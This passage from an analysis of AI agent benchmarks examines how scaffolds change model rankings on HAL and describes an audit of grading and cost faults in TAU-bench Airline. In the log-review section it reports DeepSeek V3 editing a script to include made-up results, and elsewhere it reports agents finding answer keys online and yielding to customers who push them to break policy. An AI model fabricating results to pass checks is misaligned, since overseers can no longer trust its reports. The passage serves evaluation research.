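How much a scaffold appears to help also depends on the baseline. Most comparisons are with HAL's Generalist, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that many scaffolds would look far better next to one without tools. They also found that the effect of changing the scaffold varied greatly between benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialist scaffold consistently made models more accurate and cheaper. On GAIA, the specialist scaffold helped some models and hurt others.

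### GAIA and Kendall's tau

HAL ran models on GAIA's 165 questions with the Generalist and with HF Open Deep Research, a scaffold from Hugging Face. The table shows eleven configurations with available scores on both scaffolds. The scores come from HAL's home page, its GAIA page and its *HF Open Deep Research* page.

| Model | HF Open Deep Research | Generalist | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
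| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.9% | 74.5% | +43.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 High | 25.5% | 68.5% | +43.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet High | 35.8% | 64.2% | +28.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.0% | 56.4% | +19.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4% | 32.7% | +13.3 |
| o4-mini Low | 47.9% | 58.2% | +10.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.5% | 36.4% | +7.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 24.8% | 30.3% | +5.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 49.7% | −0.6 |
| o4-mini High | 55.8% | 54.5% | −1.2 |
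| Claude Opus 4 | 57.6% | 30.3% | −27.3 |

GPT-4.1 beats Sonnet 4.5 by 19 points with HF Open Deep Research but trails it by 25 with the Generalist. Changing the scaffold therefore shifts the gap between them by 44 points, about three times the margin of error for that shift. Opus 4's drop looks more like a fault than a scaffold effect, because the model scored 64.8% with the Generalist at high reasoning effort.

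Kendall's tau summarizes such changes of order in one number. It takes every possible pair of models and checks whether both scaffolds put the pair in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means they are reversed, and 0 means they have no association. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that keep their order is (1 + tau)/2. Gundlach and colleagues found a tau of 0.17 on GAIA, so about 58% of model pairs keep their order, compared with the 50% expected if the rankings were unrelated.

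The estimate is rough because Gundlach and colleagues have at most 12 models on GAIA after keeping only the better run of any model tested at both default and high reasoning effort. Randomly shuffled rankings of 12 models give a tau between −0.43 and 0.43 about 95% of the time, so 0.17 is indistinguishable from no association. Hardy and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They estimate how much of the variation between models would persist with new tasks and scaffolds, on a scale from 0 to 1, and get 0.318 for GAIA. Unlimited tasks would raise this only to 0.325, because the uncertainty comes from the scaffolds.

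The GAIA results also limit the claim that general scaffolds are less accurate than specialized ones, which Kapoor and colleagues based on CORE-Bench Hard (where CORE-Agent won 9 of 12 comparisons) and SWE-bench Verified Mini. On GAIA, the Generalist scored higher for 8 of the 11 configurations in the table, with an average lead of 13 points across all 11, and it holds the top three places on HAL's GAIA leaderboard. It can also be cheaper, since HAL's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)* page lists that model's GAIA run at $178 with the Generalist and $452 with HF Open Deep Research.

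### The negative correlation on CORE-Bench Hard

Gundlach and colleagues report a clearly negative correlation between CORE-Agent and Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard. Only the four Claude models in the earlier table ran under both scaffolds, so there are six pairs of models to compare. Their rule uses each model's better CORE-Agent score. On those scores, two pairs keep their order and four reverse, which gives a tau of (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33.

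Three of the four reversals involve Opus 4.1, which ranks first with CORE-Agent and last with Claude Code. The fourth depends on a single task, since Sonnet 4.5 solved 20 tasks with CORE-Agent at high reasoning effort and Opus 4.5 solved 19. Tau is exactly zero with only the default CORE-Agent runs and slightly positive with only the high-reasoning runs. Claude Code clearly helped some models more than others, but the evidence that it reversed their ranking is very weak.

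Over a larger set of models, the ranking on CORE-Bench Hard is one of the more stable. For the 15 configurations run with both CORE-Agent and the Generalist, HAL's published scores give a tau of about 0.66 under the same rule. Hardy and colleagues estimate how closely model rankings match between two scaffolds and find the highest agreement on this benchmark, 0.85, compared with 0.15 on Online Mind2Web. Their data include the Claude Code runs, but these are only 4 of 56 model-scaffold pairs.

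Gundlach and colleagues find that the order of models on SciCode is also largely stable, and Hardy and colleagues report a reliability of 0.811 for that ranking. But the best agents solve only 6 of the 65 problems, so solving one or two more can move a model up several places.

### Evidence from outside HAL

The strongest contrary evidence on Claude Code comes from METR, an organization that measures the capabilities of AI models. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. In METR's *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Nikola Jurkovic compared these two products with METR's own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step, has the model rate them, and carries out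 the best one.

Jurkovic repeatedly resampled the results to see how much chance could affect the comparison. Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, than with Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Jurkovic suspected that Claude Code might need more tokens, but quadrupling its token budget to 32 million barely changed the result. However, in METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, which suggests some interaction between METR's own scaffolds and the models.

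Opus 4.5 therefore scored 36 points higher with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, but not detectably higher than with a simple loop. The two comparisons used different tasks, but they suggest that CORE-Agent was lowering the model's score. On the Open Agent Leaderboard, which tests general-purpose agents on six benchmarks, Opus 4.5 averages 73% with an agent built on OpenAI's software kit, 67% with Claude Code and 66% with smolagents, the library behind CORE-Agent. If Anthropic's tuning were the main explanation, Claude Code should have a clearer lead. The smolagents result also suggests that the library was not the problem, which leaves CORE-Agent's instructions as a plausible cause. Nobody has tested this by changing only the instructions.

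Other studies differ from that of Gundlach and colleagues on the relative importance of models and scaffolds. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, with three trials each. Each model ran with both a common scaffold, Terminus-2, and its own developer's scaffold. After accounting for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times as large as the gap between the best and worst scaffold. This ratio would have been smaller if they had tested a wider range of scaffolds or a narrower range of models. Their models ranged from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, while all four scaffolds were general-purpose tools.

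The same data can show a larger effect for scaffolds or for models, depending on the analysis. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines the public SWE-bench leaderboard, where the median spread is 15.6 points between scaffolds with the same model and 12.0 points between models in the same scaffold. But when the paper fits separate model and scaffold effects to 20 connected combinations, the range is larger for models (47.9 points) than for scaffolds (37.6). Different teams submitted these agents, so the scaffold effects also include differences in skill and effort.

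### What a leaderboard should rank

Gundlach and colleagues recommend fixing the scaffold people will deploy when the goal is to predict how models will perform in use, and taking each model's best result across several scaffolds when the goal is to find out what it can do under ideal conditions. Among the four Claude models on CORE-Bench Hard, Opus 4.1 ranks first with CORE-Agent but last with Claude Code, where Opus 4.5 ranks first. Taking each model's better result from the two scaffolds ranks them Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.

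*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* favors comparing models on a fixed scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold for coding tasks. This keeps differences between scaffolds out of the comparison, but any scaffold may suit some models better than others. HAL used CORE-Agent as a fixed scaffold, and Opus 4.5's 42% score with it was a badly misleading measure of the model's ability.

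Taking each model's best score across several scaffolds avoids that mistake but lets chance inflate the result. If a model's true success rate on a 45-task benchmark is 50% with every scaffold, chance alone gives each run's score a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points. The better of two runs will then be about 4 points too high on average, and the best of four about 8. Models that get more attempts therefore have an advantage. On CORE-Bench Hard, HAL ran four Claude models in Claude Code but did not run GPT-5 in Codex, so a best-of-several ranking would favor Anthropic.

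The Open Agent Leaderboard ranks agents, each a particular model in a particular scaffold. It gives every agent the task, the background information and the permitted actions in a common format, and reports average success and cost per task. Its developers found that the choice of model explains most of the results, although the top three agents all use Opus 4.5 and differ only in the scaffold. They also found that one scaffold feature, which narrows a long list of tools to the relevant ones, helped every model they tested.

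Rankings of systems based on existing data are much more reliable than rankings of models. Hardy and colleagues estimate a reliability of 0.990 for ranking systems on GAIA, compared with 0.318 for ranking models. The gap arises because a good match between model and scaffold is part of what a system ranking measures, but a source of error in a model ranking. But a developer can't use a system ranking to predict how a model will do in a new scaffold. For that, Hardy and colleagues recommend running the same models under several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change.

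A buyer choosing among finished agents needs only the system ranking, provided it includes cost. On the Open Agent Leaderboard, the top system succeeds 73% of the time and costs $8.54 per task. The fourth-ranked system, Gemini 3 Pro in a ReAct scaffold with tool shortlisting, succeeds 62% of the time and costs $0.66 per task.

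## TAU-bench Airline: a data leak, a grading fault and an outside audit

The comparisons so far mostly assume that HAL's recorded scores are accurate. HAL has used three scaffolds on TAU-bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark from the company Sierra, and the scores for two of them turned out to be unreliable. One scaffold's prompt contained material from the test, and the grader skipped about half of the other scaffold's conversations.

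In each of the 50 tasks, a language model plays an airline customer who wants, for example, to change a flight or cancel a booking. The agent talks to this simulated customer, looks up and edits reservations in a database, and has to follow a policy document. The grader runs the reference solution's actions on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left. It also checks whether the agent gave the customer any required information.

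### The leaked examples

Kapoor and colleagues first used the few-shot scaffold in the benchmark's official code repository, a scaffold that puts worked examples in the prompt for the model to imitate. After spending about $1,000 on these runs, they found that the examples file included tasks from the test set. They excluded the scaffold's results from their paper, which left the Generalist as the only airline scaffold in the main analysis.

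HAL removed these results from its website on December 8, 2025, according to the changelog on its *TAU-bench Airline* page. The replacement, Tool-Calling, is a simpler scaffold written for the benchmark. It puts the airline's policy in the system prompt.

The leak is hard to detect from the scores alone. In Liu's results for the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the few-shot scaffold beat Tool-Calling for five of nine models and trailed it for four, with an average lead of about 2 points. GPT-4.1 scored 51% with the few-shot scaffold and 29% with Tool-Calling, while DeepSeek V3 scored 22% and 38%. The scaffolds may differ in other ways, so these gaps don't measure the effect of the leak.

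### Reading the logs with Docent

The team found the leak with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to read agents' logs and flag those that match a written rubric. They began with a simple question for each benchmark, such as whether the agent had followed its instructions, and refined it into a decision tree. GPT-5 then applied the rubrics to 2,184 logs from AssistantBench, CORE-Bench Hard, SciCode and TAU-bench Airline.

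People checked at least 30 flagged logs for each of three rubrics and agreed with 87%, 94% and 100% of the flags. These figures measure how often a flag was right, but not how many problems Docent missed, which is much harder to check in long logs.

Some scores overstated what the agents could do. In eight cases on AssistantBench, agents came across the reference answer online, either in a copy of the benchmark or in a research paper. They did not always use it. GPT-4.1 found one answer but chose to continue the task. On CORE-Bench Hard, DeepSeek V3 ran into errors in a script and edited it to include made-up results.

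Other scores understated a model's ability. Under AssistantBench's instructions, agents should return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but under the Browser-Use scaffold's instructions, they should return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Claude Opus 4 sometimes followed the scaffold's instructions and explained why it could not answer, and the grader counted the explanation as an attempted answer. Browser-Use could therefore lower a model's score for a reason unrelated to how well the model browses.

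Kapoor and colleagues report that agents also ran into barriers in their environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing software package, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. In their detailed results, these barriers appeared in 56% of failed tasks and 2% of successful ones on AssistantBench, 44% and 28% on SciCode, and 40% and 11% on CORE-Bench Hard. The gap on AssistantBench is partly due to its rubric, which flagged only runs that ended without a final answer.

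These figures don't show that the environment caused 40% of the failures, because an agent that gets past a crash may still fail at the next step. To find out how many it caused, the team would have had to save the state of the agent and its environment at each failure, correct the error, and continue from there. They did not have the resources to do this.

The logs also showed differences between failures that all score zero. In one airline task, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000.

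The team used Docent only on task-specific scaffolds. This left out the Generalist's airline logs, which contained a different problem.

### Half of the Generalist's rollouts went ungraded

On HAL's website, Tool-Calling beats the Generalist in 10 of 12 airline comparisons, by 16 points on average. Liu's audit, published in November 2026, covered the nine models that ran under both scaffolds. On the 41 database tasks, the Generalist trailed by 13 points overall.

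This gap came from how the Generalist ends a conversation. TAU-bench grades a rollout only if the conversation formally ends, which happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist works through the task on its own, sends the customer one closing message and exits. The customer usually doesn't reply with the stop signal. In those cases, unless the agent had already transferred the customer, the grader never ran and the rollout kept a score of zero. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's rollouts but only 51% of the Generalist's.

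For example, suppose two scaffolds each solve 40 of 100 tasks. The grader checks all of the first scaffold's rollouts, so it scores 40%. It checks only 50 of the second scaffold's rollouts, including 20 of the successes, and the other 50 count as failures. The second scaffold scores 20%, although it solved just as many tasks. In general,

published score = share graded × success rate among graded rollouts

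Leaving out the ungraded rollouts gives the right score only if the graded rollouts are typical. That holds in this example, where 20 of 50 is 40%, but it did not hold for the Generalist. Its published score on the 41 tasks was 30%, so its success rate among graded rollouts was 0.30/0.51, or 59%.

Liu instead graded the missing rollouts by replaying the agents' recorded actions in the benchmark's environment and applying the benchmark's usual grading rule. This raised the Generalist's score from 30% to 43%, which implies that about 27% of the ungraded rollouts had succeeded. For the nine models run under both scaffolds, the regrading eliminated the 13-point gap between the scaffolds.

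| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |

The Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, but mostly by a few points. Even o3's 11-point gap is well within the margin of error, which is about 21 points for one run of 41 tasks per scaffold. The correction also reverses the order of 48 of the 351 pairs among the 27 runs. If there are no ties, Kendall's tau between the published and corrected rankings is about 0.73.

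Most of the Generalist's gain comes from tasks whose reference solution only looks things up, where an agent can pass the database check by leaving the database unchanged. Tool-Calling benefits from the same rule, so the comparison is fair, but it is weak evidence that the two scaffolds serve customers equally well. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's score rises only from 28% to 33%. Those new passes are more convincing, because the agent made the required change itself in all 23 newly passed rollouts. Liu gives no separate score for Tool-Calling on these tasks, so a gap between the scaffolds could remain.

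### Doubled costs and the grader's actions

Separately, HAL's cost column counts some model calls twice. These calls pass through both a wrapper and the provider's own client, and the harness logs each. The two log entries contain the same response and token counts, and HAL's code added the counts together. Liu found that the reported usage was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. For Tool-Calling with Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning effort, the site lists $149.98 for a run that cost $74.99.

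Whether a run's listed cost is doubled depends on the scaffold and the model's provider. On SciCode, all ten runs with the zero-shot scaffold have correct costs, while most runs with the other scaffolds cost about half the listed amount. The 64-fold cost gap between o4-mini Low with the zero-shot scaffold and o3 with the tool-calling scaffold may therefore be only 32-fold. The team removed duplicate log entries before using Docent, but not before calculating costs.

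Another fault affects the airline logs but not the scores. TAU-bench's grader carries out the reference actions in the same environment the agent used, and the environment adds them to the agent's list of actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of the 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record shows the complete correct sequence. Anyone who trains a model on these records, or counts the agents' steps, is therefore including some of the grader's actions.

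Liu also found errors in tau2-bench, a newer version of the benchmark that HAL did not use. These occurred when saved conversations were regraded with newer code. In the worst case, the regrading command misidentified the type of agent in four files of telecom tasks and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the command still finished normally. Even a correct, announced fix to the banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

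### Faults in the tasks themselves

A rollout that reaches the grader can still get the wrong score if the task is faulty. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied 13 models on TAU-bench Airline, all run with a tool-calling scaffold and HAL's harness. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks on which stronger agents did relatively worse. They then used two language models to judge whether failed attempts should have passed, and checked each task by hand.

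The outside auditors found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had reference solutions that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. In one task, the tool for upgrading a customer's cabin changed the price but not the cabin.

Without the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 (the chance that five attempts at a task all succeed) rises from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Part of this increase is built into the method, since removing tasks with very low success rates is bound to raise the average. Better evidence that the tasks are faulty comes from a team at Amazon, which separately examined the same benchmark and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. The language models were less reliable on their own. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, and the manual check confirmed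 23 of them.

Faulty tasks can also hide scaffold effects. If every agent fails the same half of the tasks, a 20-point difference between two scaffolds on the other half shrinks to 10 points overall.

Kirgis and colleagues also looked at 13 of the sound tasks, in which the customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were roughly equal.

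### HAL's response and Liu's proposed checks

Liu reported the three HAL faults on September 3, 2026. On October 7, a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three and added disclosures to the site. The airline page now describes the Generalist's scores as lower bounds that are not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's. As of November 3, the team had not changed the archived logs.

Liu could find the faults without running any agents because HAL publishes its logs and a script to decrypt them. Liu needed the models' raw output, not just the scores, to tell the models' actions from the grader's. Liu also used the logs to correct the audit itself, which had at first counted 73 graded Generalist rollouts as ungraded. But publishing the logs did not guarantee that anyone would check them, and Liu's report came almost a year after the HAL paper announced the logs' release in October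 2025.

Liu proposes several cheap checks:

- Publish the share of rollouts graded beside each score. A label such as "accuracy 30%, graded 51%" would have warned readers about the Generalist.
- Count only the outermost log entry for each model call, and report how much larger the total over all entries is. A ratio of exactly two points to double counting.
- Record whether the agent, the simulated customer or the grader took each action.
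- State which version of the grading code produced each score, and publish the changes whenever regrading alters old results.
- Include a list of known errors in the log archive itself, because people who have already downloaded the logs may never see a notice on the website.

### Which of HAL's findings change

The airline results no longer support the claim that general scaffolds are less accurate than specialized ones. Kapoor and colleagues cite three benchmarks for this claim, but give counts only for CORE-Bench Hard and SWE-bench Verified Mini. Neither has a simulated customer who must end the conversation, so this grading fault cannot explain the Generalist's lower scores there. Other silent faults are still possible. It would be especially useful to know how many rollouts the grader checked in the o3 run on SWE-bench Verified Mini that cost $586 and solved no tasks.

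None of the three faults Liu reported affects the accuracy figures for Online Mind2Web or GAIA, so the model-scaffold interactions on those benchmarks still hold. The double counting does make the cost comparisons less reliable.

The airline results also weaken the claim that the Generalist is cheaper, which is based on 20 of 24 comparisons on the other two benchmarks. On the airline tasks, the Generalist's listed cost is higher than Tool-Calling's in 11 of 12 comparisons. In eight of those, it is more than twice as high, which double counting alone cannot explain.

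HAL's finding on reasoning effort is also affected. Kapoor and colleagues report that more effort failed to raise accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Three of those 21 come from the Generalist's airline runs, but the same three models improved with more effort under Tool-Calling: Claude Opus 4.1 from 50% to 52%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 44% to 52%, and o4-mini from 36% to 56%. Using the Tool-Calling results instead would reduce the count to 18 of 36.
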